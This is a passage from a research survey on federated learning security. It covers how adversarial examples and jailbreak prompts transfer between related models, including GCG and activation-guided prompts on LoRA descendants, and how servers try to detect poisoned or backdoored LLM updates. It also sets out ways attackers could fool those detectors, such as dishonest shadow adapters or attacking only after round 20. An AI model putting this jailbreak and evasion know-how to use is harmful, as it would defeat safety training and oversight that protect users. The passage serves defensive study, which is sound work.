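Some clients cannot easily read the weights they hold. Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, point out that apps such as Gboard encrypt or wrap the local training, so a user would have to break into the app to get the model. They tested an attack that needs only the clients' data. Attackers took part honestly in a federation of 100 clients that trained an image classifier, then pooled their own data to train a substitute. With data from three clients, the strongest attack fooled the federated model with over 80 percent of the altered images that had fooled the substitute, counting only images whose originals the federated model had classified correctly. Transfer fell when the server averaged more clients per round and when the clients' data differed more, probably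 because the substitute then resembled the federated model less.

Hiding the weights is therefore only a partial defence on phones. It is hardly possible in a federation of hospitals or banks, because each member normally trains the model on its own machines.

### Attacks between clients, and adversarial training

Kim and colleagues measured these attacks among 40 clients with non-IID data. The tasks were to classify small photographs (CIFAR-10) and celebrity portraits (CelebA), and to tell real news articles from fake ones. They compared FedAvg with local training, in which each client trained alone on its own data, and with FedEM, a personalised method in which the clients jointly trained three models and each client used its own weighted blend of them.

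They then repeated all three with *adversarial training*, the standard defence against adversarial examples. The model trains on altered inputs with their correct labels, so that it learns to resist them:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell(w;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The inner step finds the most damaging change $\delta$ within the limit $\varepsilon$, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. In federated adversarial training, each client performs both steps on its own data, and the server averages the results as usual. The table shows accuracy in percent on unaltered inputs, inputs that a fellow client altered, and inputs that an outsider altered using a separately trained model.

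| Training method | Photographs: unaltered | Fellow client | Outsider | News: unaltered | Fellow client | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 93 | 0 | 2 | 61 | 0 | 25 |
| Local | 38 | 33 | 38 | 79 | 23 | 48 |
| FedEM | 76 | 13 | 21 | 76 | 26 | 48 |
| FedAvg, adversarial | 80 | 30 | 77 | 61 | 0 | 61 |
| Local, adversarial | 30 | 28 | 28 | 79 | 48 | 40 |
| FedEM, adversarial | 66 | 48 | 62 | 79 | 52 | 53 |

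Without a defence, another client could make the FedAvg model fail on every input. Attacks on photographs barely transferred between locally trained models, but those models were inaccurate even without an attack because each was trained on so little data. FedEM fell between the two in both attack transfer and accuracy.

Adversarial training protected the shared photograph classifier well against outsiders but much less well against clients, because clients also receive the adversarially trained model and can search it for inputs that fool it. On news articles, adversarial training made no difference to attacks by clients.

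Combining FedEM with adversarial training, a method Kim and colleagues call pFedDef, gave the best protection against fellow clients. They report that it raised robustness by at least 60 percent compared with federated adversarial training. The 60 percent is the relative gain on the photographs, where accuracy under attack rose from 30 to 48 percent but accuracy on unaltered images fell by 14 points. On the portraits, accuracy under attack rose from 18 to 35 percent with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

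One likely reason for the gain is that the combination made the clients' models less alike. Kim and colleagues measured how far an input has to move in the direction of an attack before each model changes its answer, and compared these distances between clients. The average difference was 4.5 with FedEM alone and 32.7 with adversarial training added.

When clients' data became more alike, FedEM and federated adversarial training became easier to attack, while pFedDef became harder to attack. The FedEM result makes sense if the clients' models also became more alike. But federated adversarial training uses a single shared model, so its copies were identical throughout, and something other than model similarity must also have made attacks easier.

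In a simpler form of personalisation, clients trained the adversarially trained FedAvg model further on their own data. This made it about as robust as pFedDef, though its ordinary accuracy eventually fell.

The news task is weaker evidence about language models than it may appear. The language model BERT turned each article into a list of numbers, and a small classifier used the list to classify the article. The attack apparently altered those numbers directly. A real attacker would have to find words that produce the altered numbers, and such words may not exist.

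### What adversarial training costs

Each PGD step takes about as much computation as training on one example. If a client alters half of its examples with ten steps each, as in these experiments, training takes about $1 + 0.5 \times 10 = 6$ times as much computation whenever it makes a fresh set. Kim and colleagues reduced this by reusing altered examples for several rounds. They found little further gain beyond altering 30 percent of the data with five steps, which would reduce the factor to 2.5. Clients with fast hardware can make extra altered examples to compensate for clients that lack the computing power to make any.

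Finding adversarial inputs could take far more computation for a language model, because an attacker cannot change a word by a small amount and has to search through combinations of words. A standard method for finding jailbreak prompts is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which repeatedly swaps tokens in a string attached to the request. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Zhe and colleagues, 2025) ran GCG for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, or 256,000 candidates for a single prompt. A client could not do that for every training example. It could alter the model's internal numbers instead, which takes much less computation, but that raises the same doubt as the news task.

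### A bound on the difference between two clients

Xiong and colleagues tried to explain mathematically why adversarial examples transfer between clients. Suppose that an attacker with weights $w_A$ crafts an input $x'$, and that the victim's model has weights $w_V$. They measure transfer by the gap between the two models' losses on that input:

$$T = \big|\,\ell(w_A; x', y) - \ell(w_V; x', y)\,\big|.$$

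A smaller gap means stronger transfer. The proof assumes that the loss is *Lipschitz continuous* in the weights, which means that it can change only so fast as the weights change. If $L$ is the maximum rate, then

$$T \le L\,\lVert w_A - w_V \rVert .$$

Two models with nearly the same weights must therefore have nearly the same loss on any input, including a hostile one.

The next step is to limit how far apart the weights can be. Both clients start the round from the same global model, so the distance is zero at first. It then grows because the clients have different data, and because two models that have already separated respond differently even to the same data. The training method, FedProx, holds this back by penalising each client for moving away from the global model. Let $D$ be the difference between the clients' data, measured by adding up the differences in how common each label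 is:

$$D = \sum_{c} \big|\,p_A(c) - p_V(c)\,\big|.$$

Let $\eta$ be the size of a training step, $G$ the largest gradient, $\gamma$ the maximum rate at which gradients change with the weights, and $\mu$ the strength of the FedProx penalty. After $m$ local steps,

$$T \le L\,\eta\, G\, D\,\big(1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^{m-1}\big), \qquad b = 1 + \eta(\gamma - \mu).$$

The printed theorem has a plus sign where the proof multiplies, and its data term is always zero because both sets of proportions add to one. The version above follows the proof and uses the measure of data difference from the experiments.

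A small bound on the difference between the attacker's and victim's losses can guarantee a successful attack. Suppose there are ten classes, $x'$ raises the attacker's own loss to 6, and the bound is 1. The victim's loss is then at least 5. Any loss above $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ means the model gives the correct class a probability below one tenth, so another class must have a higher probability, and the victim misclassifies $x'$.

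When the bound is large, the attack might fail on the victim's model, or it might work even better there than on the attacker's own. With a bound of 20, for example, the victim's loss could be anywhere from 0 to 26. The theorem therefore does not show that clients with unusual data are safe.

The bound may often be too large to be useful in practice. If $b = 1.1$, the sum in brackets is about 16 after ten local steps and about 138,000 after 100. The proof also assumes that examples with the same label look alike at every client. Two hospitals with the same mix of diagnoses would have $D = 0$ even if their doctors wrote notes in different languages. Free text has no short list of labels, so it is hard to say what $D$ should measure there.

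### Testing the bound

Xiong and colleagues tested their theory on image classifiers in federations of 10 or 100 clients, using CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Attacks succeeded less often as the distance between the two clients' weights grew. The gap in loss tended to grow with the difference in data, but the relationship was fairly loose, with rank correlations of just over 0.4 and 0.5 on the two datasets.

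In the main comparison, however, accuracy under attack was below 1 percent for every undefended model, whether or not the clients' data were alike. One model trained on non-IID data correctly classified 87 percent of unaltered photographs but almost none of those altered by an attack. The clients' models probably stayed too similar for the differences in data to matter, since every client restarted from the global model each round and made at most three passes over its data.

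Federated adversarial training was less effective on non-IID data. With one type of network, accuracy on attacked photographs was 78 to 84 percent when the data were evenly divided, but only 45 to 49 percent when they were not. Xiong and colleagues added a learned filter that weakens the parts of an image most useful to an attacker. On photographs with non-IID data, the filter raised accuracy by about 5 points with that network and by 8 to 9 with a larger one. On house numbers, it raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

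They also write that adversarial training works only against attacks that appear in the training data. They did not test this, and their results suggest that the limit is not strict. A model trained with their defence on PGD examples still classified 80 to 85 percent of evenly divided photographs correctly under four other attacks. But all four are closely related to PGD and follow the gradient of the model's error. A prompt that persuades a chatbot to play a role differs from PGD much more, and protection against one kind of jailbreak may not carry over to another.

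### Jailbreak prompts on related language models

A client that wants harmful answers for itself can retrain its own copy to stop refusing, so it does not need an attack that transfers to other copies. Transfer matters when someone else's copy acts on the attacker's text, for example when an assistant reads incoming email. None of the studies discussed here tested whether jailbreak prompts transfer between clients' copies of a federated language model. The closest evidence comes from models fine-tuned centrally from the same base model.

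Tan and colleagues fine-tuned each of eight safety-trained chat models on five tasks, including mathematics, programming and general instructions. They then made jailbreak prompts using only the original model and tried them on its fine-tuned versions. Prompts made with the GCG attack worked on both the original and the fine-tuned version 9 to 40 percent of the time, depending on the model. When GCG could search the fine-tuned version directly, it succeeded 30 to 70 percent of the time. Prompts made on the original therefore succeeded about a third to a half as often as those made on the fine-tuned version.

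A method designed for transfer did much better. The attacker fine-tunes several models from the same base, observes which jailbreak prompts still work on them, and looks for patterns in the base model's internal activity that predict which prompts will. Prompts chosen this way worked 63 to 89 percent of the time on other models fine-tuned from that base, which the attacker had never seen. Those models still refused almost all harmful requests without a jailbreak, so a loss of refusals during fine-tuning does not explain the result.

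The most relevant result for federations is that the prompts worked 66 to 85 percent of the time on descendants fine-tuned with LoRA, as often as with full fine-tuning or slightly more often. This is expected if the weakness lies in the base weights, which LoRA does not change. A client should succeed at least as often as this attacker, since it has the trained adapter as well as the base model.

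Many of these prompts also worked more than 60 percent of the time on descendants of a different base model, although a matching base usually gave better results. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found a similar pattern among 20 open models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They measured similarity by whether two models group the same harmless prompts together, and transfer by how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. Very similar models never showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar models showed strong transfer. The bound for classifiers likewise makes transfer likely between similar models without ruling it out between dissimilar ones.

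By contrast, an image optimised to jailbreak one model almost never worked on others in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024), a study of more than 40 models that answer questions about pictures. The image always worked on the model it was made for, but training that model further also weakened the image's effect. With one image, a model scored about 87.5 percent for harmful and useful answers after one pass through the training data and about 40 percent after three passes, compared with about 30 percent without an attack.

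This suggests that a client's old copy becomes less useful as training continues. But Schaeffer and colleagues also found that an image optimised on eight very similar models at once transferred well to most close relatives. A client that saves the global model in every round it joins would have a collection of similar models like this.

In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) got a similar benefit from a single model by randomly disturbing its weights while they optimised the image. They tested the images on descendants of the model that had received extra safety training. Ordinary attack images worked 24 to 71 percent of the time when that training left the vision component unchanged, and never when the training altered it. Images made with the random disturbance and a guiding text prompt worked at least 86.5 percent of the time in every case. The researchers measured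 success by searching for stock phrases, so these rates may overstate how many answers were harmful. Still, the results show that an ordinary attack's failure is poor evidence that two models share no weakness.

Existing defences helped only modestly against the prompts designed by Tan and colleagues. Adding refusals of harmful requests to the fine-tuning data lowered the success rate on four model families from 67–89 percent to 52–75 percent. Their own defence, which lowered it to 18–31 percent, has the owner secretly rearrange and rescale the base model's weights before fine-tuning, without changing its answers. In a federation, the server would have to send the rearranged model to every client, so this defence might stop outsiders but not a hostile client.

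### A test with federated copies

The claim that clients' language models share jailbreak weaknesses is currently based on evidence from image classifiers and centrally trained language models. Honest clients would be enough for a direct test. Ten clients could jointly fine-tune a safety-trained model with LoRA, then each personalise it by training it further on their own data or keeping part of their adapter private. Each client would develop jailbreak prompts on its own copy, and the researchers would try them on the other nine.

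The most important comparison is between prompts made on a fellow client's copy and prompts made on the public base model. If the fellow client's prompts work no better, the weakness comes with the base model and joining the federation gives an attacker no advantage. Membership is a risk if they work much better. Prompts from an unrelated model would show how much of the transfer does not depend on shared weights, and plain harmful requests would show how many refusals the fine-tuning had removed. Repeating the test with similar and dissimilar data, and with copies from earlier rounds, would show how different two models must be before transfer weakens.

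With 100 harmful requests per client, each version of the test would need 1,000 optimised prompts. Tan and colleagues ran about 4,000 prompt searches just to measure how well GCG worked directly on the fine-tuned models, so the amount of computation should not be an obstacle.

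## Whether the server can tell hostile updates from honest ones

Unlike a crafted prompt, a hostile update has to pass through the server, so a server that could recognise it could discard it. Ye and colleagues tried six established defences against clients that trained on harmful answers, and none helped much. Yet *Safe-FedLLM* and *FedGraph*, both from 2026, report that hostile clients are easy to detect. The results conflict mostly because the experiments differ in how many clients take part in each round, what data the honest clients hold, and what information the server has about the attack beforehand.

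### How the main rules work

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no rule based on a weighted sum of updates, including averaging, tolerates even one client that can send arbitrary updates. As in model replacement, the client can choose an update that offsets its small weight and cancels the other clients' contributions. Robust aggregation rules therefore replace the average or remove some updates before averaging.

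| Rule | What the server does | When it should work |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Takes the middle value of each parameter | Most clients are honest and their values lie close together |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest | The server drops at least as many values at each end as there are hostile clients |
| Krum | Keeps the one update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours | Honest updates form the tightest group |
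| DnC | Finds the direction in which updates vary most and removes those furthest along it | The attack causes the largest differences, and the server can guess the number of attackers |
| FoolsGold | Lowers the weight of clients whose past updates are very alike | Hostile clients resemble one another more than honest ones do |
| ClippedClustering | Shrinks large updates, groups them by direction and keeps the larger group | Most clients are honest and push in similar directions |
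| FLAME | Keeps the main group by direction, caps update sizes at the median and adds noise | As for ClippedClustering, with enough noise to erase whatever gets through |
| FreqFed | Converts each update into frequencies, groups clients by the low ones and keeps the largest group | Most clients are honest and hostile training changes the low frequencies |

If three clients send 0.1, 0.2 and 5.0 for some parameter, the mean is 1.77 and the median is 0.2. An attacker who sent 5,000 instead of 5.0 would not change the median. But a group of hostile clients can shift it. Suppose 3 hostile clients all send higher values than any of 12 honest clients. The median of the 15 values is then the eighth-lowest honest value, whereas without the hostile clients it would fall between the sixth and seventh. This shift is larger when the honest values are more spread out, and it can recur in every round.

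Guarantees for robust aggregation can also weaken as the number of parameters grows. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) proved good error bounds for the median and trimmed mean, but only by assuming that honest gradients are fairly well behaved. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) reports that under weaker assumptions, the error of both rules grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while the best possible rule avoids this growth. The LoRA adapters in *FedGraph* have 16,777,216 parameters, a number whose square root is 4,096. Real updates probably cause much less error than the worst case, but at this size the worst-case bound is too loose to offer much assurance.

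Krum compares whole updates. Let $n$ be the number of updates in a round and $f$ the number of hostile ones the server expects. The score of update $i$ is its total squared distance to the $n - f - 2$ updates nearest to it, the set $N_i$:

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta^i - \Delta^j \rVert^2 .$$

Under Krum, the server keeps the update with the lowest score. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. Krum's guarantee requires $n \ge 2f + 3$, but a careful attacker can get a harmful update selected even within that limit. In an experiment by Bhagoji and colleagues, one hostile client among ten sent harmful updates trained to look ordinary, and Krum selected them in 26 of 40 rounds.

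These rules do work against crude attacks. Han and colleagues used Multi-Krum to counter the client that sent random numbers, and it also held up when three in ten clients did so. They also found that defences can lower accuracy when nobody is attacking, so they call nearly all of them impractical. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023), which introduced ClippedClustering, tested eight rules against five attacks and found that every rule had limited robustness.

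### Harmful training that resembles ordinary training

Ye and colleagues tested the median, trimmed mean, Krum, DnC, FoolsGold and a rule called Residual, which gives less weight to parameter values that deviate from the general trend. With LMSYS-Chat as the honest data and BeaverTails as the hostile data, the safety score was 66.15 without an attack and 25.96 under plain averaging. The six rules produced scores between 23.65 and 27.88.

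The abstract gives the largest improvement as 4 points, but the results include slightly larger ones. Krum raised one score from 11.35 to 16.73, and DnC raised another from 9.42 to 15.19 in a federation of 100 clients. On the cruder phrase-search measure, DnC raised the score by 15 points in one setting. None of these gains came close to restoring the safety of the model trained without hostile clients.

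Ye and colleagues argue that honest and hostile updates look much the same because ordinary and harmful data both teach the model to answer directly. To check this, they assigned each of five datasets, three honest and two harmful, to two clients and compared the clients' updates at round 100. The similarities between updates showed no clusters. Krum gave two honest clients a weight of zero.

Round 100 may have been too late to look, however. Zhao and colleagues found that the sign of a backdoor in clients' updates peaks early and fades once the model has learned the behaviour. If training a model to give harmful answers follows the same pattern, the hostile updates could have stood out in round 5 and blended in by round 100. *FedDetox* (2026) claims more broadly that backdoors escape a search for statistical outliers because the attacker keeps hostile updates similar to honest ones.

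### Rounds in which most clients are hostile

The server in these experiments also drew only three of the ten clients per round, which would have hampered any rule that trusts the majority. There are $\binom{10}{3} = 120$ ways to draw three clients from ten. With three hostile clients, the number of draws that contain at least two of them is

$$\binom{3}{2}\binom{7}{1} + \binom{3}{3} = 21 + 1 = 22,$$

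or the 18 percent of rounds mentioned earlier.

Suppose an ideal rule removes every hostile update when hostile clients are a minority in the round, but keeps only hostile updates when they are the majority. With three hostile clients, it would cut the hostile share of training from 30 percent to 18 percent. That would help little, since a share of 20 percent was enough to destroy most of Llama-3.1-8B's safety under plain averaging. With four hostile clients, the rule would cut the share from 40 percent to 33 percent, and with five it would make no difference.

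Krum's guarantee fails even sooner, because with $n = 3$ the condition $n \ge 2f + 3$ holds only if $f = 0$. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover any round that includes a hostile client. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses an adapted version that needs only $f < n/2$, which allows one hostile client in three.

Larger samples would help. If the server drew five of the ten clients, hostile clients would be the majority in 21 of 252 possible draws, about 8 percent. If it used all ten, they would never be the majority. But sampling cannot be the whole explanation, because the comparison of updates at round 100 covered all ten clients and still showed no clusters.

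### Medical questions, mathematics and a mixture

Li and colleagues avoided the sampling problem in their jailbreak experiments with medical and mathematics questions by having all 15 clients, three of them hostile, take part in every round. They tested four rules on Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct. The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench in percent, which was 1.3 before training.

| Rule | Honest clients: medical | Mathematics | Half and half |
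|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 83.5 | 49.5 | 77.5 |
| Median | 84.5 | 40.5 | 80.0 |
| Geometric median | 83.5 | 46.5 | 76.0 |
| DnC | 1.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0 | 3.0 | 81.0 |

The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Neither it nor the ordinary median helped much with any of the data. DnC stopped the attack completely when the honest clients trained on medical questions, but did worse than plain averaging when they trained on mathematics.

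Li and colleagues blame mixed data for the failures, but that can't explain why DnC failed on mathematics alone, where all the honest clients had the same kind of data. DnC removes whatever varies most. If solutions to mathematics problems vary more than answers to medical exam questions, the largest differences may have been among honest clients, and DnC may have removed some of them. Removing three honest clients would raise the hostile share from 20 to 25 percent.

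ClippedClustering also failed on the mixed data, perhaps for a simpler reason. The rule keeps the larger group, and with six medical clients, six mathematics clients and three hostile ones, neither honest group is a majority. If the hostile clients were grouped with either, they would make up a third of the nine clients the server kept.

This is a serious weakness because organisations usually federate to combine different data. However, all of these results come from one model, and the table is based on so few runs that repeating them might change individual cells.

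### A classifier trained to recognise hostile updates

*Safe-FedLLM* describes a defence that uses a small classifier, called a *probe*, instead of comparing clients with one another. Before the federation starts, the server trains the probe on updates labelled as honest or hostile. These updates come from simulated local training in which half the clients are hostile.

The probe uses only the changes to the LoRA $B$ matrices in the model's first layer. The number of trainable parameters reported for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.41 million, fits adapters on two weight matrices per layer. In that case the probe uses 40,960 numbers, or 1.2 percent of the update. If $x$ is the list of these changes, the probe scales it to length 1 and computes

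$$s = \sigma\!\left(a^\top \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert} + c\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where training has set $a$ and $c$. The result $s$ is the estimated probability that the update is hostile, and the usual cut-off is 0.8.

There are three variants, which differ in what the probe examines:

- *Step-Level* applies the probe after each of a client's ten local training steps. The client's weight depends on the proportion of steps that looked honest, with recent rounds counting more.
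- *Client-Level* applies the probe only to the final update and averages the results over the rounds in which the client took part.
- *Shadow-Level* has each client train a second adapter that exists only for checking. If the probe flags a proportion $\rho$ of its steps, the client's weight is multiplied by $(1-\rho)^7$, which is 0.48 when a tenth of the steps look hostile and 0.008 when half do.

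The probe evaluates each update separately, so a round can still be usable when most of its clients are hostile. If the server draws two hostile clients and one honest one, it can give the hostile updates almost no weight and rely almost entirely on the honest one. It skips the round if the average weight falls below 0.2, as it would if all three clients were hostile.

The table shows MD-Judge safety scores when three in ten clients are hostile. In each row, the "best older rule" is the one that scored best out of seven older rules, which include Multi-Krum, DnC, FoolsGold and FLAME.

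| Model | Hostile data | Honest data | No attack | Plain averaging | Best older rule | Step | Client | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat | 75.77 | 14.81 | 20.58 | 76.35 | 65.96 | 77.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | WildChat | 53.85 | 7.88 | 7.69 | 52.50 | 54.81 | 51.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MaliciousGen | LMSYS-Chat | 75.77 | 12.31 | 15.38 | 74.42 | 78.08 | 79.04 |
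| Llama-3.1-8B | MaliciousGen | WildChat | 52.69 | 5.77 | 5.96 | 52.50 | 55.77 | 51.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat | 96.15 | 44.23 | 67.12 | 58.46 | 56.73 | 96.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BeaverTails | WildChat | 95.00 | 37.69 | 64.62 | 72.12 | 75.77 | 95.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MaliciousGen | LMSYS-Chat | 96.73 | 31.35 | 69.23 | 92.12 | 73.27 | 96.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MaliciousGen | WildChat | 95.77 | 26.35 | 62.31 | 95.38 | 95.77 | 96.35 |

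Shadow-Level restored every score to about its level without an attack. The other two variants did almost as well on Llama but were less reliable on Qwen, and DnC beat both in the fifth row. The older rules recovered a good part of Qwen's safety in every setting, so we can't conclude that they fail against harmful training in general. Perhaps hostile updates stand out more when they have to undo a model's existing caution, as seems to be the case with Qwen.

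The defence did little harm to the models' usefulness. With Shadow-Level, MT-Bench scores were 3.20 to 4.12 on Llama, slightly above those with plain averaging, and 5.06 to 5.68 on Qwen. The worst result was Step-Level's score of 3.02 in the second row, compared with 4.17 without an attack.

On Llama, Client-Level caught every hostile update in all 16 settings, with hostile shares from 20 to 50 percent, but it also flagged between 2.5 and 17 percent of honest updates. Shadow-Level, also on Llama, caught at least 99 percent of hostile updates and flagged fewer than 1 percent of honest ones. But it doubled the memory needed for training, from 20.6 to 41.2 gigabytes, which some clients could not spare.

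### Clients that agree too much

*FedGraph* proposes a method that needs no labelled attacks. Honest clients send varied updates because their data differ, while hostile clients working towards the same hidden behaviour send similar ones. FoolsGold relies on the same idea, but *FedGraph* uses the whole pattern of similarities.

The server computes the cosine similarity between every pair of updates, which measures how closely their directions match, and links two clients if their similarity exceeds 0.8. It then describes each client by three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how near it is to the rest. Finally, the server looks for a group of similar clients that includes more than half the federation and discards all other clients.

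In two examples with four hostile clients and six honest ones, the hostile clients were all linked to each other. The honest clients had no links in one example and were all linked to each other in the other. In both, the honest clients had nearly identical descriptions, so the server could keep them as a group, but it could not have done so if most clients had been hostile.

The main tests used Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. All ten clients took part in every round, and up to four were hostile, with half of their examples poisoned. The reported detection rate was 95.5 percent, with 2.33 percent of honest updates wrongly discarded. These figures are averages over five kinds of trigger for one model and one attack goal, which was to make Llama respond negatively. In that setting, the attack success rate fell from between 44 and 92 percent to zero. Depending on the trigger, FLAME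 caught between 8 and 31 percent of the hostile updates, and FreqFed caught between 1 and 45 percent. Both discarded about half of the honest updates, so they may have mistaken the tightly grouped hostile updates for the consensus.

Results for other attack goals are good but less consistent. According to the abstract, attack success rates are consistently below 10 percent, yet one jailbreak attack still worked 21 percent of the time on Llama and another worked 18 percent of the time on Mistral. Two attacks meant to make Llama refuse ordinary requests worked 15 and 18 percent of the time.

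The results for sentiment misclassification look much worse, with success rates of 29 to 50 percent. In this test the attacker wants the model to mislabel film reviews whenever the trigger appears. But the rates were about as high without the trigger. On Llama, they were 34 to 45 percent without it and 37 to 46 percent with it. If many of the test reviews were negative and the attacker wanted the answer "negative", a sound model would also score well above zero. The increase caused by the trigger is a better measure, and on Llama it was at most 12 points, compared with 22 to 30 under plain averaging. The defence may therefore have worked better here than the success rates suggest.

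When only one client in ten was hostile, its updates had no other hostile updates to agree with, and detection fell to between 30 and 40 percent. The server also discarded about a tenth of the honest updates. The paper argues that a lone attacker achieves little anyway, since the attack's success rate without the defence averaged about 10 percent. But the rate was 37 percent for one of the five triggers. With three hostile clients, the method detected only 17 percent of hostile updates for another trigger, and the attack succeeded slightly more often with the defence than without it.

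It is also hard to tell whether the defended models were useful. *FedGraph* reports a *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token, of 353 with the defence and 255,749 under plain averaging. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so if the test used that model, plain averaging did worse than picking tokens at random. Even 353 is very poor for a model of this kind, and the measurement itself may be faulty.

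### Why the results conflict

A trained probe can detect hostile updates that distance-based rules miss, as a numerical example shows. Suppose an update is a list of 40,000 numbers, each client's own data moves it a distance of 10 in a random direction, and harmful training adds a shift of 2 in a direction common to all hostile clients. Random directions are almost at right angles in so many dimensions, so two honest updates are about $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} \approx 14.1$ apart. An honest update and a hostile one are about $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2 + 2^2} \approx 14.3$ apart, and this difference of 1 percent is too small for any distance-based rule to use effectively.

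Along the common direction, however, honest updates vary by only about $10/\sqrt{40{,}000} = 0.05$. The hostile shift of 2 is 40 times as large. A probe that has learned this direction from labelled examples would find the hostile updates easily. So the updates can form no clusters, as Ye and colleagues report, and still be separable by a simple classifier, as *Safe-FedLLM* reports.

*FedGraph*'s method would fail in this example. The cosine similarity between two hostile updates would be $4/104$, or about 0.04, far below the threshold of 0.8. The hostile clients in *FedGraph* probably agreed much more because many of them trained the model to give the same short reply, whereas those in Ye and colleagues' work used varied harmful answers. In *FedGraph*'s jailbreak tests, the honest examples also appear to have been refusals of harmful requests. If so, honest and hostile clients taught opposite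 behaviour, and the explanation that both teach direct answers would not apply.

*FedGraph* tested non-IID data that was uneven in text length, not subject, and average detection fell only to 85 percent in the most uneven setting. Nobody has shown that the method works on the mixture of medicine and mathematics on which DnC and ClippedClustering failed.

The studies also sampled clients differently. *FedGraph* and Li and colleagues used every client in every round, while Ye and colleagues and *Safe-FedLLM* used three of ten. Sampling leaves the server fewer updates to compare in each round, but it could reduce this problem by keeping updates from earlier rounds. In *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026), the server stores each client's latest changes to the model's normalisation layers and compares new updates with the whole collection. With 200 clients, 40 percent of them hostile, this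 produced better language models than six other defences across three model types. But the hostile clients trained on wrong words, which is a cruder attack than training on fluent harmful answers. LoRA also normally freezes the normalisation layers, which would leave the server no changes to compare.

### Unfamiliar attacks and dishonest reports

The probe is trained to recognise particular kinds of attack, which is both its great advantage and its main limitation. *Safe-FedLLM* trained and tested it on separate examples from the same four datasets, so it was never tested on an unfamiliar kind of attack. The attack in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, which teaches the model to refuse requests on one topic, would be a good test. The model's safety scores stay high under this attack, so checking for harmful answers would not reveal it. The server also needs a new probe for each base model, and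 every client must start from the same adapter values that the server used when training the probe.

*FedGraph* tests its method, which needs no examples of an attack, against five kinds of trigger and four attack goals. This is the broader test, but the hostile clients in each attack shared a goal. The paper finds that attackers who try to hide by using fewer clients or less poisoned data weaken their attack. It does not test hostile clients that deliberately make their updates differ from one another. *FedLNS* excludes from its scope attackers who imitate honest changes to the normalisation layers or use fake identities.

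Two of the probe's three variants also depend on the clients' cooperation. Step-Level needs each client to report its adapter after every local step, and Shadow-Level needs each client to train its second adapter on the same data as the first. The server can't verify that clients do either. A client willing to train on harmful data could presumably also train its second adapter on harmless data. Shadow-Level has the best results in the table, but it's the variant an informed attacker could most easily fool.

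Client-Level needs only the update that the client has to send anyway, so its results are the ones to rely on if a client lies. On Llama they are nearly as good. Because the probe becomes less accurate as the global model changes, the server fixes each client's weight after round 20 in both Step-Level and Client-Level. A client that behaved honestly for 20 rounds and then attacked would keep its good weight for the remaining 80. *Safe-FedLLM* does not test this attack, although five rounds of harmful training were enough to do lasting damage in Li and colleagues' experiments.

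### The conflict with secure aggregation

Almost all of these defences need the server to examine individual updates, whether to take a median, find neighbours, compare directions or run a probe. Secure aggregation prevents this by hiding individual updates from the server.

The server could try to detect attacks by dividing the clients into groups, adding up the updates securely within each group, and applying a robust rule to the sums. In a small federation, a few hostile clients can contaminate most of the groups. If the server divides ten clients into five pairs at random and three clients are hostile, the chance that two of them share a pair is $3 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = \tfrac{1}{3}$. In the other two-thirds of cases, three of the five sums contain a hostile update, so honest sums are no longer the majority.

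Some defences do not require the server to inspect individual updates. Clients can prove cryptographically that a hidden update is within a size limit, but harmful training produces updates of ordinary size. The server can also add noise to the sum of the updates. *FedGraph* reports that, in one test, strong noise reduced the success of all five backdoors to zero but also turned the model's answers into gibberish.

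Giving up secure aggregation would make it easier for the server to reconstruct the clients' training data. Federations of hospitals might accept this risk if they trust whoever runs the server, and they could forbid reconstruction by contract. Protected hardware of the kind Google uses for Gboard is in principle a better compromise, because a program could check each update without showing it to the operator. None of the studies discussed here ran its defence on such hardware.

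### A common test

The studies could be compared properly if one group of researchers ran all the defences in the same federation. A reasonable design would have ten clients, three of them hostile. It would vary the number of clients the server uses per round (three or all ten), the honest clients' data (conversations, medical questions, or a mixture of medicine and mathematics), and what the attack teaches the model (harmful answers, refusals on a chosen topic, or a backdoor). For each attack, the researchers would train the probe only on examples of the other two.

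The comparison should include plain averaging, Multi-Krum, DnC, ClippedClustering, FLAME, *FedGraph*'s method and the Client-Level probe. It should also include an ideal server that knows which clients are hostile, to show how much any detector could achieve. It should measure the finished model's safety and usefulness as well as the detection rate, because a few missed updates may or may not matter.

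That makes 144 runs. *Safe-FedLLM* reports about 2.6 hours for a run of 100 rounds with three clients each, and a simulation with ten clients per round would take roughly 3.3 times as long. The total is about 800 hours, or five weeks on one machine. A second stage could then give the attackers full knowledge of the defences that did best and let them wait until after round 20.

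## Whether a damaged global model can be repaired

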